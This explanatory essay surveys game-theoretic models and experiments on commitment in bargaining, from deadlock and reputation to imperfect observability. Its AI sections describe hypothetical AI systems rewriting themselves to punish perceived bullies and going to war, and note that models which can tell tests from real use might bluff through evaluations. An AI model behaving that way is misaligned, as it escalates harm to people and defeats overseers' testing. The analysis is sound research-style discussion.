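In *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Dutta (2011) describes a close variant. Two people dividing $10 announce their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to $10 or less, each gets what they asked for and half of anything left over. If they add up to more, each can stick to the demand or back down and accept what the other has offered. If both stick, they get nothing.

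Backing down may carry a cost, such as lost face, and when the bargainers make their demands, neither knows how large it will be. In the simplest version, the cost is either zero or more than the whole $10, and a bargainer who faces the higher cost is stuck. Each is stuck with probability q, independently of the other. Each then learns their own cost, but not the other's, before deciding whether to back down.

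For any q, there is an equilibrium in which both sides make incompatible demands and deadlock with probability q², the chance that both are stuck. If q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of deadlock. Roughly, someone who raises a demand gains if they are stuck and the other person is free, which has probability q(1 − q), and loses the money if both are stuck, which has probability q². The gain is more likely than the loss, and the gamble therefore attractive, exactly when q is below one half. So people are tempted to overreach when commitment is occasional. When commitment is very likely, the equilibrium with incompatible demands wastes the money nearly every time.

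*Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007) models a negotiation with no private information. Both negotiators know the size of the gain to be shared and that the other is rational, and each can make an irrevocable commitment at a small cost. In the two equilibria where neither side randomises, one side gets everything. The only symmetric equilibrium ends in disagreement with high probability.

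A simple example shows how high. Suppose each side can pay 10 cents to commit to demanding the whole $10, or can stay flexible. If both stay flexible, they split the money evenly, and if only one commits, the other gets nothing. Let x again be the probability that a side commits. Committing brings in 10(1 − x) − 0.10 dollars on average, and staying flexible brings in 5(1 − x). These are equal when x is 0.98. Both sides then commit 96% of the time, wasting the $10, and each makes an average of 10 cents. The drivers in Chicken did better because yielding still gave them a payoff of 1. Here, a side facing a committed opponent gets none of the $10 whether or not it commits, so the 10 cents is the only reason to hold back.

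Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 version of the model suggests that bargaining is less safe when commitments sometimes fail. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* gives the intuition. If your opponent has certainly committed to taking everything, you may as well stay flexible and save the cost of committing. But if their commitment has a small chance of failing, you are tempted to commit too, betting that yours will hold and theirs will fail.

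In the $10 example, suppose each commitment holds nine times in ten, and a side whose commitment fails is flexible again. Against an opponent who tries to commit to taking everything, staying flexible is worth 50 cents on average, because one time in ten the opponent's commitment fails and they split the money. Trying to commit as well is worth 85 cents, after subtracting the cost of committing. So both sides try, and 81% of the time both commitments hold and neither side gets anything. With perfect commitments there were also equilibria in which one side gave way, but these no longer exist.

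The two economists later studied commitments that wear off at random times, after which a negotiator can make a new one. Both sides still begin with incompatible demands, but instead of staying deadlocked, they wait until one side's commitment wears off and then agree. Commitments that wear off faster lead to more equal terms, and a more patient negotiator can expect a larger share.

### Models and experiments in which the deadlock goes away

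These results depend heavily on what makes a commitment hold. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a commitment succeeds with a fixed probability, however greedy the demand. Dutta argues that people decide whether to back down based on what the other side has left them.

Suppose A demands $9 of the $10 and B demands $6, and that each would lose $2 by backing down. If A backs down, A gets the $4 that B offered, for a net gain of $2 after the loss. If B backs down, B gets only $1, for a net loss of $1. So B holds firm and A backs down. The more modest demand wins because it leaves the other side enough to gain from backing down.

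In Dutta's model, the costs can take any value within a range, and both sides learn them almost exactly before they decide whether to back down. If both face the same cost, deadlock can't be part of an equilibrium, since each would rather have made the smaller of two incompatible demands. If their costs are independent, deadlock disappears when high costs are sufficiently likely. Dutta thinks political disputes are often like this. When the Indian activist Anna Hazare and the government made incompatible demands over an anti-corruption bill, neither could know beforehand whom the public would support. Rallies and opinion polls soon showed that Hazare had far more to lose by retreating, and the government backed down.

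The order of moves also matters. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, two sides that can commit and take turns making offers always reach a deal immediately. The number of bargainers can matter too, depending on the voting rule. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, each party can declare that it will reject anything below some threshold, and these declarations bind with a given probability. If everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the gains. Equilibria without waste exist only when commitments are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. If a deal needs only a majority, even a large one, no equilibrium is wasteful, probably because the others can leave out anyone who asks for too much.

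*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) is the best test with people of what happens when both sides can commit. In each of 16 rounds, 288 students in Jena were paired with new partners to divide €12. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, only the responder could commit beforehand to a minimum share. In another, both players could do so at the same time. A third group played an ordinary ultimatum game. The commitments were unbreakable, and both players saw them before the proposer made an offer.

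A self-interested responder who can commit should demand €10 and leave the proposer €2, but no responder did. Responders' commitments averaged about €6.45, and they clustered even more tightly around an even split when both players could commit. Proposers also committed to an even split, although in theory they had nothing to gain by committing. In the late rounds of both commitment games, players wasted almost no money, while the ultimatum game continued to produce costly rejections. So letting both sides commit did not lead to the predicted conflict, and the players ended up with more money in total.

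That is good evidence that the crash isn't inevitable, at least among people who share a sense of what is fair. Chlaß and Miettinen think the players cared about returning kindness and about leaving each other a fair range of options. The game also made agreement easier, because when two people are splitting €12, €6 each is an obvious demand that both can commit to without conflict. Chicken has no such middle point, and neither does a bargain in which the two sides disagree about what an even split would be.

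### Two definitions of bullying

Kokotajlo's most concrete example of a disaster involves such a disagreement. Two AI systems think for a while about game theory and commitment races, and each modifies itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. Neither wants to exploit the other, but they disagree about which requests are reasonable. One regards any demand beyond the *Nash bargaining solution* as bullying, and the other uses the *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* as its standard. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

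The Nash solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what they would have without an agreement. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the best agreement in which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain. The two solutions are the same when the sides are in the same position, but otherwise they can differ.

Suppose the two systems share a computer that is free for 12 hours a day. System A could use all 12 hours, while system B could use at most 6. Each system values every hour it can use equally, and neither gets any without an agreement. The Nash solution gives them 6 hours each, because 6 × 6 is the largest possible product of their hours. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 8 hours and B 4, because each then gets two thirds of its maximum. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution,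 A insists on 8 hours and B on 6, which is more than the 12 available. Each treats the other's demand as bullying and carries out its punishment.

If they had adopted each other's rules, A would have asked for 6 hours and B for 4, leaving 2 hours to spare. So different principles lead to conflict only when each side's principle happens to favour that side. Unfortunately, an agent that chooses a rule early to protect itself has some reason to prefer a rule that favours it.

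The systems also can't count on reaching the same rule by studying the theory, because the theory supports more than one. Tatur found in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that when commitments are very unlikely to bind, the results approach a generalised form of the Nash solution. In a model by Dutta (2024), as the penalty for backing down becomes extremely large, the stable outcomes approach the Kalai solution, which divides the gains in a fixed proportion. Two capable systems that started from different assumptions about commitment could therefore each have a reasonable argument for a rule that the other had committed to punishing.

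Kokotajlo says the stakes justify much more work on preventing such wars, though he doesn't claim we should expect them by default. In his example, the two systems could have avoided war by finding out what the other meant by bullying before committing, but each was trying to protect itself before they met.

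## What makes a commitment binding

The two AI systems that went to war over the meaning of bullying fought because neither could drop its rule, though both would have been better off if either had done so on the day they met. People can rarely commit themselves so firmly, and an opponent who sees that they could still back down can hold out for a better deal.

### Paying for a release

Schelling's house buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. If he had bet only $500, he would still rather pay $19,000 and lose the bet than go without the house, and a seller who knew this would keep asking for more than $16,000. The penalty has to be larger than $4,000, the most the seller could otherwise get from him above $16,000.

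Schelling himself pointed out that the seller can undo even a large bet by paying the third party, say, $100 to call it off. The third party collects the $5,000 only if the buyer pays more than $16,000, and the seller can threaten to prevent that by selling at $16,000. The threat is believable because the seller would sell at that price anyway if the bet stood. The third party therefore gets nothing unless he accepts the $100. Once he does, the buyer is free to pay more, and the haggling starts again.

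The third party might hold out for more than $100, since the release could be worth up to $4,000 to the seller. But then the seller is still bargaining, just with somebody else. Schelling thought that most contractual commitments move the negotiation to another person in this way, in the hope that this person will be harder to reach or less willing to give way.

The bet is weak because the penalty is just a payment to a third party, who can waive it. If the seller had to spend thousands of dollars on travel to find the third party, the buyer would be bound to that extent. Schelling suggested betting with many people at once, so that finding them all would cost too much. For a similar scheme involving royalties, he imagined firms that depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. Such a firm would refuse the $100 because taking it would put off future customers.

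### Agents and reputations

A buyer can also commit by sending someone else to negotiate. Suppose a company's directors authorise an agent to pay at most $16,000, and their rules don't let them meet again for several months. The agent can't offer more, and the directors aren't available to raise the limit. Schelling saw the same advantage in American officials who negotiate under a law that Congress clearly won't reconvene in time to change. Sending a messenger with a fixed offer also works if he doesn't have time to ask for new instructions.

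Some agents are useful because they have more to lose from backing down than the person they represent. A motorist who threatens to sue over a minor accident may well drop the matter. But his insurance company will have to settle many other accidents, so it needs to avoid a reputation for empty threats.

The insurance company is staking its reputation, which Schelling considered a potent means of commitment and sometimes the only one. A union that bargains with many employers can do the same, because the other employers would learn of a retreat and ask for similar terms. An employer with one plant and one union can't convincingly claim that a concession would lead others to ask for the same. Staking a reputation also requires an audience that sees both the opening demand and the final settlement, so a side with no public of its own may try to keep the other side's public from observing the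 negotiations.

Commitments like these are often partial. A union leader who gives way may lose his job, or may only have an unpleasant meeting with the members, and he can still back down if the consequences are mild enough.

### Commitments that can be broken at a price

In Abhinay Muthoo's *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (1996), two bargainers announce at the same time the share they each want. Either can later accept less but loses something by backing down, and both know from the start how large these losses would be. If the demands clash, they reach the Nash bargaining solution, which here maximises the product of their gains after subtracting these losses. Under certain assumptions about the losses, there is only one equilibrium, and a bargainer's share increases with their own marginal loss from backing down.

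Suppose A and B are dividing $10, and each pays a penalty for accepting less than it first demanded. The penalty is $2 for every dollar A concedes, but only $1 for every dollar B concedes. If B asks for $5, A does better by asking for $6 than by asking for $5. The demands then total $11, and the compromise is $5.75 for A and $4.25 for B. A has conceded 25 cents and pays a 50-cent penalty, which leaves it with $5.25. B has conceded 75 cents and pays a 75-cent penalty, which leaves it with $3.50.

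B would have done better to ask for $4. With demands of $6 and $4, neither can gain by asking for more. If A asked for $7, the compromise would give A about $6.33, but backing down would cost A $1.33, leaving only $5. So in equilibrium A gets $6 and B gets $4.

When each cost is a fixed amount per dollar, a for A and b for B, A's share of the money is

(1 + a)/(2 + a + b).

When retreating would hurt A more, any given concession does A more harm, so A concedes less in the compromise. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of two governments in a dispute over territory. A minority government in a strong democracy could lose a great deal by retreating from its public demands, while an unelected government may lose almost nothing, so the minority government can expect to get more of the land.

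The 1996 model in effect lets the bargainers keep negotiating after their demands clash. In *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, Dutta (2012) examined the case where each can only stick to its demand or accept the other's offer, as in the earlier models of deadlock. This case has many equilibria instead of one, but increasing what a bargainer would lose by backing down still raises both the least and the most it can get.

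| Cost per dollar of backing down | A's share of $10 in Muthoo's model | A's share of $10 in Dutta's model |
|---|---|---|
| $1 for A, $1 for B | $5.00 | $3.33 to $6.67 |
| $2 for A, $1 for B | $6.00 | $5.00 to $7.50 |
| $20 for A, $10 for B | $6.56 | $6.45 to $6.77 |

Dutta's version also explains why A can't just ask for nearly everything. Take the middle row again, and suppose B expects A to demand $8. B could settle for $2, but does better by demanding $4.50, which makes the total $2.50 too high. If B accepted A's offer of $2, backing down by $2.50 would cost B more than the $2, so B won't do it. A can accept B's offer of $5.50, pay $5 for backing down and still end up with 50 cents, so A gives in. A's high demand ends up committing B, because it makes backing down cost B more than B would get.

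Neither side backs down in these equilibria, because both know what each would lose by retreating and they choose compatible demands. Real governments often must guess how much their opponents would lose, and Muthoo warns that deadlock is likely if their demands clash and both would lose a great deal by retreating.

### Imitating someone obstinate

A bargainer can gain from a commitment they haven't made, as long as the other side thinks they might have made it. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) assumed that each bargainer has a small chance of being obstinate, meaning that they will never accept less than their opening demand, and is otherwise flexible. Since neither bargainer knows which type the other is, a flexible one can imitate an obstinate one by not giving in.

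The result is a contest of waiting, which Levin (2006) likens to a *war of attrition* in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes on the model. In a war of attrition, both sides lose something by continuing, and whoever quits loses the prize. The longer a bargainer holds out, the more likely they seem to be truly obstinate.

To see who gives in first, suppose A demands $7 of the $10 and B demands $5. Whoever gives in gets what the other's demand leaves, which is $5 for A and $3 for B. Each has a 1% chance of being obstinate, and each day of delay makes any deal worth about 1% less to both of them.

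Suppose A is flexible and considers waiting one more day. Waiting costs A about 5 cents, or 1% of the $5 it could have now, but A gains $2 if B gives in that day. A therefore breaks even if B has a 2.5% chance of giving in each day. B loses only 3 cents by waiting a day and also stands to gain $2, so B breaks even if A has a 1.5% daily chance of giving in. In equilibrium, each gives in at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. If B were more likely to give in, A would always wait, and B would have no reason to delay.

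Each day that B doesn't give in therefore raises the probability that B is obstinate by about 2.5% of its previous value. For A, the increase is 1.5%. If both probabilities start at 1%, A would become certain that B is obstinate after about 184 days, and B would become certain about A after about 307. But a flexible A has no reason to continue once it is sure that B will never give in. Waiting makes sense for both only if they become certain about each other on the same day.

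A's and B's reputations for obstinacy can reach certainty together only if A gives in at the very start with a probability of about 84%. If A doesn't give in then, the chance that A is obstinate jumps from 1% to about 6%, and both reputations reach certainty on day 184. If both are still holding out after that, they are both obstinate and will never agree, which happens in one in 10,000 cases.

The greedier bargainer usually concedes first, because the other side's modest demand leaves them a good offer. The better the offer, the more they lose by waiting to accept it. Dutta notes that in models of this type, a player can lower their demand to make the other side more likely to concede at the start.

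The waste shrinks as obstinate people become rarer. If each side has a 0.1% chance of being obstinate, A gives in at once about 94% of the time. Abreu and Gul found that delay disappears as this chance approaches zero. If there are also enough different obstinate demands to imitate, the two sides split the money in inverse proportion to their impatience, so someone who loses 1% a day by waiting gets twice as much as someone who loses 2%. Who makes offers, and in what order, hardly matters provided both sides can make them often.

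Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2008), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, added obstinate types to a laboratory version of the game and found that subjects imitated them, roughly as the theory predicts. Obstinate types' commitments may be very rare, but they change how everyone else bargains.

### Commitment power that nobody can see

Flexible bargainers in that model profit from being hard to tell apart from obstinate ones. The same difficulty can also prevent someone who can keep a commitment from gaining anything by it. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studies a person who offers a contract and may later break it. Only she knows how tempted she will be to break it. Li finds that everyone who offers such a contract earns only what the person least able to commit would earn if her weakness were public.

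The main example is a loan. A borrower offers an interest rate and an investor decides how much to lend. The loan pays for a project worth twice the amount borrowed. The borrower then either repays with interest or defaults, in which case a court gives her property to the investor. She will default if her property is worth less than she owes, so the more property she has, the more she can credibly promise to repay.

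With convenient numbers, suppose first that the investor knows how much property she has.

| | Borrower with $240,000 of property | Borrower with at least $750,000 of property |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate offered | 20% | 50% |
| Amount lent | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Amount owed | $240,000 | $750,000 |
| Borrower's gain | $160,000 | $250,000 |

The poorer borrower can't do better by promising 50%, because the investor knows that she wouldn't pay it on a loan of $500,000.

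Now suppose the investor can't see the property. If he lent $500,000 to anyone who offered 50%, the poorer borrower would make the same offer, earn $1 million from the project and let the court take her $240,000, for a gain of $760,000. The investor can therefore no longer believe the offer, and the richer borrower no longer benefits from being able to keep it.

Li rules out a middle course in which both borrowers offer the same rate, the richer one repays, the poorer one defaults, and the investor lends a cautious amount that reflects the risk. The argument uses the *Intuitive Criterion*, a standard assumption in such models. Roughly, observers shouldn't attribute an unexpected offer to someone who could only lose by making it. The richer borrower can offer a slightly lower rate and accept a slightly smaller loan. Someone who plans to default gains nothing from the lower rate, because she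 never pays the interest, and the smaller loan leaves her worse off. The investor should therefore conclude that the new offer comes from someone who will repay. Since the richer borrower gains by making this offer, she won't keep to the shared rate.

The only offer left is one that even the poorer borrower would honour, so both offer 20%, borrow $200,000 and gain $160,000. Li concludes that a credit rating helps a borrower only by ruling out the weakest people she might be mistaken for, because everyone within a grade borrows on terms that suit the weakest borrower in it.

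Li's model is about promises to pay, and its result may well not apply to threats. If it did, an agent that had truly bound itself but couldn't prove it would do no better than one that hadn't. In Chicken, however, suppose all drivers claim to have thrown away their steering wheels, one in ten is telling the truth, and nobody can check. B should swerve if A is more likely to drive straight than in the mixed equilibrium. When c is −10, that equilibrium probability is 1 in 12, so one honest claim in ten is enough to make B swerve. The liars win too, because they can see that B will swerve and can safely drive straight.

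Since B swerves, the liars never have to reveal themselves. In Li's model, the borrower has to repay or default every time, and the investor loses money when he trusts a borrower who defaults.

### Can software tie its hands more tightly?

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo says he thinks advanced AI systems will find it much easier than people to make drastic commitments, because they can "just alter the code". By contrast, Inigo Montoya, the swordsman in *The Princess Bride*, vowed lifelong revenge only because somebody had murdered his father. Kokotajlo also describes a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat was harmless because she couldn't have carried it out. Kokotajlo once resolved to become an updateless agent, one that follows the policy that looked best from an earlier standpoint regardless of what it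 learns later. He is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to that resolution.

The examples make it plausible that human weakness prevents many foolish commitments. But an agent that can change its own code isn't necessarily bound by the change, because it may be able to reverse it later. To be binding, the change has to remove either the agent's ability to reverse it or its wish to. An agent that now wants to punish anyone who offers less than $5 has no reason to reverse the change, but one that still cares only about money does, so it has to be made unable to.

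The other side must also have reason to believe that the change is real. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* suggests that computer systems could be much better than people at letting others see their inner workings and at making sophisticated conditional commitments. Smart contracts, which are programs on a shared ledger that move money automatically when certain conditions hold, might also help.

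The simplest way for A to show B that it is committed is to reveal its source code. This can work well for a short program, since anyone who reads code can see that a ten-line program rejects every offer below $5. (Programs that can read each other may even be able to cooperate where they otherwise couldn't trust each other.) But B also needs to know that A is actually running that program and that nobody will replace it before the decision.

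Sealed hardware could supply part of this evidence. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key. B can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the program A has published. If they match, B has good reason to believe that the protected area contains the published program.

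B then relies on the chip's maker and on the secrecy of the key. In 2025, academic researchers extracted such keys from Intel server processors by tapping the connection between the processor and its memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which A's operator has, and the operator may also have a motive to fake a commitment. Even perfect hardware can prove only what one program is doing. If the operator also runs a second copy that is allowed to accept $4, proof that the first copy will refuse it gives B little reason to treat the commitment as binding.

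A smart contract would solve only part of the house buyer's problem. He could lock up $5,000 in a program that destroys the money if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. The seller would have no third party to pay off, and the money would be lost instead of transferred to someone else. But the program relies on somebody to report the price, and the seller can approach that person instead. The buyer can also evade the limit by paying $16,000 for the house and another $2,000 nominally for the curtains.

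### Operators and rescuers

Companies that run today's AI systems can usually patch them, retrain them or switch them off. They can typically rewrite a system's negotiating instructions in seconds. Such a system resembles Schelling's buying agent, except that the company, unlike the agent's board of directors, is always available to change the instructions. If the system refuses to accept less than $5, B can ignore it and pressure the company, much as the seller went to the third party.

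An operator who can change an agent's instructions makes its commitments less binding, but this may not help the other side in a fast confrontation. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws away the steering wheel needs the commitment to last only until the other driver has chosen. Similarly, if two trading programs settle their business in a fraction of a second, no manager can change their instructions in time. A threat has to last longer, because the threatener must still be bound after the other side refuses. An operator's ability to intervene therefore weakens slow commitments and long-lasting threats more than quick commitments.

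An operator could try to make a system's commitment binding by giving up its own access to the system, but it would then be unable to correct mistakes. The access it needs for repairs would also let it back down on the system's behalf. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, doesn't bind the model, because anyone with a copy can retrain it, even though the company can't recall the copies.

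People outside the bargain may also undo a commitment. In 2016, someone exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum network, and took tens of millions of dollars' worth of the network's currency. The contract's code allowed this, but most of the network's users then adopted a revised version of the ledger that gave the investors their money back.

The same may happen with threats. The more damage a crash would do to bystanders, the more reason they have to stop it, whether by cutting the power or by giving the driver another steering wheel. B may refuse to yield, hoping that the bystanders will step in. But if they can't interfere with A's commitment, this hope makes the crash more likely.

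### What a neural network will do

A ten-line program is easy to check, but today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers. Even if B could verify all these numbers, B would have no general way to predict from them what the system will do in a new confrontation.

B can test A's commitment by running a copy of A in simulated standoffs. Suppose the copy holds firm in all 300 of them. If the real standoff were just another draw from the same set, B could be about 95% confident that A backs down less than 1% of the time. But A loses nothing by holding firm in a simulation. Recent language models can often tell a test from real use, so a system that had learned to bluff might pass every test and then back down in a real standoff.

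This uncertainty gives B only limited protection. If a crash would be disastrous, B should swerve even when there is only a small chance that A will hold firm, and tests that fall far short of proving A's commitment could easily leave a chance that large. By contrast, someone asked to lend money or disarm in return for a promise will usually want much stronger evidence that the promise will be kept.

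Engineers could get round the difficulty by letting the network handle the conversation while a short, readable program decides whether to accept the offer. That works for a rule like "never accept less than $5", but not for "resist bullies but grant reasonable requests", because only the network has the judgement needed to recognise a bully. The commitments that are easiest to prove are therefore likely to be crude, and will also reject offers that their makers would have been glad to accept.

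## Whether the other side sees the commitment

A commitment that anyone could check is still useless if the other side doesn't learn of it in time. In the examples so far, B has either seen A throw away the steering wheel or seen nothing. Real observation is usually less clear-cut, because people mishear, misread and mistake what they see. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) claimed that even the slightest chance of such a mistake eliminates the first mover's advantage. The borrowers in Li's model had trouble showing that they could keep a commitment, whereas here everyone knows that the commitment would hold and B is unsure only whether A has made it.

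### A clerk who is wrong one time in 100

Bagwell's example has a leader and a follower, which can be pictured as two firms. The leader can expand its output or keep it normal, and the follower can cut its output or keep it normal. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) gives the payoffs, with the leader's first in each cell.

| | Follower cuts back | Follower stays normal |
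|---|---|---|
| **Leader expands** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader stays normal** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader stays normal, because this pays 1 more than expanding, whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and stays normal too, so each gets 4. If the leader chooses first and the follower sees the choice, the leader expands. The follower then does best by cutting back, which gets it 2 instead of 1, and the leader gets 5.

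Now suppose the follower relies on a clerk who watches the leader's factory and reports whether it has expanded. The clerk is honest but is wrong one time in 100, and both firms know this.

There is no equilibrium in which the leader always expands. If there were one, the follower would be certain of the expansion before hearing the clerk's report. If the clerk then reported normal output, the follower would treat the report as one of his rare mistakes and cut back anyway. But if the follower cuts back whatever the clerk reports, the leader does better to keep output normal and collect 6.

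The outcome in which both firms stay normal doesn't have this problem. The follower is certain that the leader hasn't expanded and dismisses any report that it has, so a leader who expanded anyway would get 3 instead of 4.

The same reasoning applies if the clerk is wrong one time in a million. When he is never wrong, a report of normal output has to be true, and even a follower who was sure of the opposite must respond to it. Any chance of error, however small, gives a follower who is already certain a way to explain the report away. Bagwell showed that the pure equilibria of the game with an unreliable signal are exactly those of the game in which both sides choose at once. (This assumes that any signal can follow any choice, and that the follower never has two equally good responses.)

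### A leader who is slightly unpredictable

The follower ignores the clerk only because it is certain what the leader has done. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's claim depends on considering only pure equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which the leader keeps nearly all of the advantage.

If the leader has expanded with probability m, cutting back gives the follower 3 − m on average, and staying normal gives it 4 − 3m. These are equal when m is one half, so the follower should cut back whenever it thinks expansion is more likely than not.

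Suppose the leader expands 99 times in 100. In 10,000 plays it expands 9,900 times, and the clerk wrongly reports normal output 99 of those times. It keeps output normal the other 100 times, and the clerk correctly reports this 99 times. A report of normal output is therefore right exactly half the time, and the follower does equally well whichever choice it makes after one. If the follower cuts back after about 49% of reports of normal output, and after every report of expansion, the leader also does equally well with either choice. Neither firm can gain by changing its strategy, and the leader gets about 4.99.

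More generally, if the clerk is wrong with probability e, the leader expands with probability 1 − e. After a report of normal output, the follower cuts back with probability

(1 − 4e)/(2 − 4e).

The leader's average payoff is 5 − e/(1 − 2e), where e is the probability that the clerk is wrong. If the clerk is wrong one time in ten, the payoff is still about 4.88. Turocy's calculations show that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the clerk is right at least three quarters of the time.

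There is also a mixed equilibrium in which the leader expands only one time in 100 and gets about 4.01. So there are again three equilibria, and the theory gives no way to tell which to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a selection rule, based partly on Harsanyi and Selten's work, that picks the equilibrium most favourable to the leader.

In that equilibrium, though, the leader has to stay normal now and then to keep the clerk's reports informative, but it earns the same from either choice, so it gains nothing by keeping to the right proportions. By contrast, when both firms always stay normal, each would lose by doing anything else.

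In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) examined whether the result generalises to games with any number of leaders and followers. They showed that, unless the payoffs are a special case, at least one of the outcomes that backward induction would pick changes little when there are small errors in observation. *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* describes a class of exceptions, in which the value of the leader's action depends on prices that other people set.

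### What a population would learn

Another way to choose between the equilibria is to ask which one people would reach by trial and error. Oechssler and Schlag (1997) studied populations of leaders and followers who gradually adopt whatever has been working, in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*. Most of their results favour Bagwell's equilibrium.

If one of 200 leaders starts to expand while the rest stay normal, clerks with a 1% error rate will correctly report about one expansion per round and wrongly report about two. A follower who hears of an expansion is therefore right to ignore it, and the leader who expanded loses by doing so. In Oechssler and Schlag's model of a finite population, this protects the outcome in which leaders have no first-mover advantage whenever the population is larger than 1 divided by the error rate, here 100. If people experiment only rarely, the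 population ends up at that outcome nearly all the time.

The equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens prefer is less stable. When almost every leader expands, followers who always cut back do slightly better than followers who listen to the clerk, because he occasionally misleads them. Once about half of the followers have stopped listening, leaders do better by staying normal. As leaders switch, followers do better by listening again. In the standard model of this process, the population circles the equilibrium without ever settling, but in a modified version it settles.

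Oechssler and Schlag found only one process that reliably leads to the first-mover advantage. It assumes an infinite population in which everyone who reconsiders their strategy knows exactly what proportion of the others is using each strategy, an assumption they call somewhat unrealistic.

Their result for finite populations covers fewer cases when signals are very reliable. If the clerk is wrong one time in a million, it applies only to populations of more than a million. They found no general answer for smaller populations.

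### A little doubt goes a long way

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, made a simpler objection. A real follower has some doubt about the leader's preferences, beliefs or good sense, so they can't be completely certain of the leader's move without looking. That gives them a reason to listen to the clerk.

In Bagwell's example, a little doubt about what kind of leader the follower faces is enough to restore the advantage of committing first. Suppose that 2% of leaders always expand, perhaps because their owners like big factories, and another 2% never do. Before hearing from the clerk, the follower must then put the chance of expansion between 2% and 98%. A report of expansion raises even a 2% chance to about 67%, and a report of normal output lowers even a 98% chance to about 33%. The follower therefore does best to always believe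 the clerk, and an ordinary leader who knows this expands, averaging a payoff of 4.98 instead of 4.02. This is now the only equilibrium. The advantage returns in full as long as each kind of stubborn leader is more common than the clerk's mistakes.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also considered a follower who either sees the leader's choice perfectly or sees nothing, and a leader who doesn't know which. In their example, the leader commits and keeps the whole advantage if the follower sees the choice at least three quarters of the time. With Bagwell's payoffs, more than half the time is enough. A follower who sees nothing still cuts back, because it expects the leader to have expanded. The leader usually can't risk being seen not to expand.

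So a lost message can do much less harm than a false one. If the clerk is off sick two days in five but never wrong, the leader still gets 5. If he comes in every day and makes one mistake in 100, there is an equilibrium in which the leader gets only 4.

### Chicken through a dirty windscreen

In Bagwell's model, the leader's advantage depends on the follower reacting to the leader's move, because the leader expanding while the follower cuts back is not an equilibrium when both choose at once. In Chicken, A holding firm while B yields is an equilibrium even when both choose at once, so A's advantage can survive an unreliable signal.

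Suppose A moves first and either throws away the steering wheel and drives straight, or swerves. B sees A's choice through a dirty windscreen and misreads it one time in 100. If B is sure that A will throw the wheel away, B swerves no matter what it thinks it sees. A then gets 4 and has no reason to do anything else.

With an unreliable signal, A's favourite outcome is still an equilibrium, but so is the opposite one. If B is sure that A will swerve, B drives straight, and B blames the dirty windscreen if it seems to show a steering wheel flying out of the window. A expects this, so A swerves and gets 1, A's worst payoff short of a crash. If the windscreen were clean, subgame perfection would exclude this outcome, because B would have to swerve after seeing the wheel go.

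As before, B should swerve if the chance that A will drive straight is above 1/2 when c is 0, or above 1/12 when c is −10. If B seems to see A throw away the wheel, B's choice depends partly on how likely B thought that was before looking. The next table shows how likely B must have thought it was for B to swerve.

| Chance that B misreads what A did | c = 0 | c = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,090 |
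| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

If a crash would be disastrous and the error rate is 1%, B would have to be more than 99.9% sure beforehand that A wouldn't throw out the steering wheel. Few drivers should be that sure about a stranger. But the table covers only accidental mistakes. If A might throw out a spare wheel as a trick, B needs more than the sight of a wheel to believe that A can no longer steer.

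If B either sees A's commitment clearly or doesn't see it at all, the outcome that A dislikes disappears once B sees the commitment often enough. B has to see it more than one time in four when c = 0, and more than 11 times in 14 when c = −10, because A then risks a much worse crash whenever B misses it.

### A test with envelopes

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's claim on 120 economics students in Berlin. They divided the students into three groups of 40, each with 20 leaders and 20 followers. The payoffs were small sums of money in the same order as Bagwell's. Each student played five rounds, each with a different partner.

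In two groups, the leader wrote down a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope, and then drew one of 100 numbered chips. Depending on the number, the experimenters wrote either the true choice or the opposite on the outside and sealed the envelope. What they wrote was wrong one time in 100 for one group and one time in ten for the other. The follower wrote a decision on the envelope before opening it. In the remaining group, followers saw the leader's true choice.

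| Chance of a false signal | Leaders who committed in round 1 | Leaders who committed in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The first round partly supports Bagwell, since leaders were much more cautious when one signal in ten was false. But they soon learned that followers believed the envelope. Huck and Müller ran another session with a 10% error rate, 22 students and ten rounds. Only 3 of the 11 leaders committed in the first round, but 9 did so in each of the last three. The other two said they wanted to avoid the lowest payoff.

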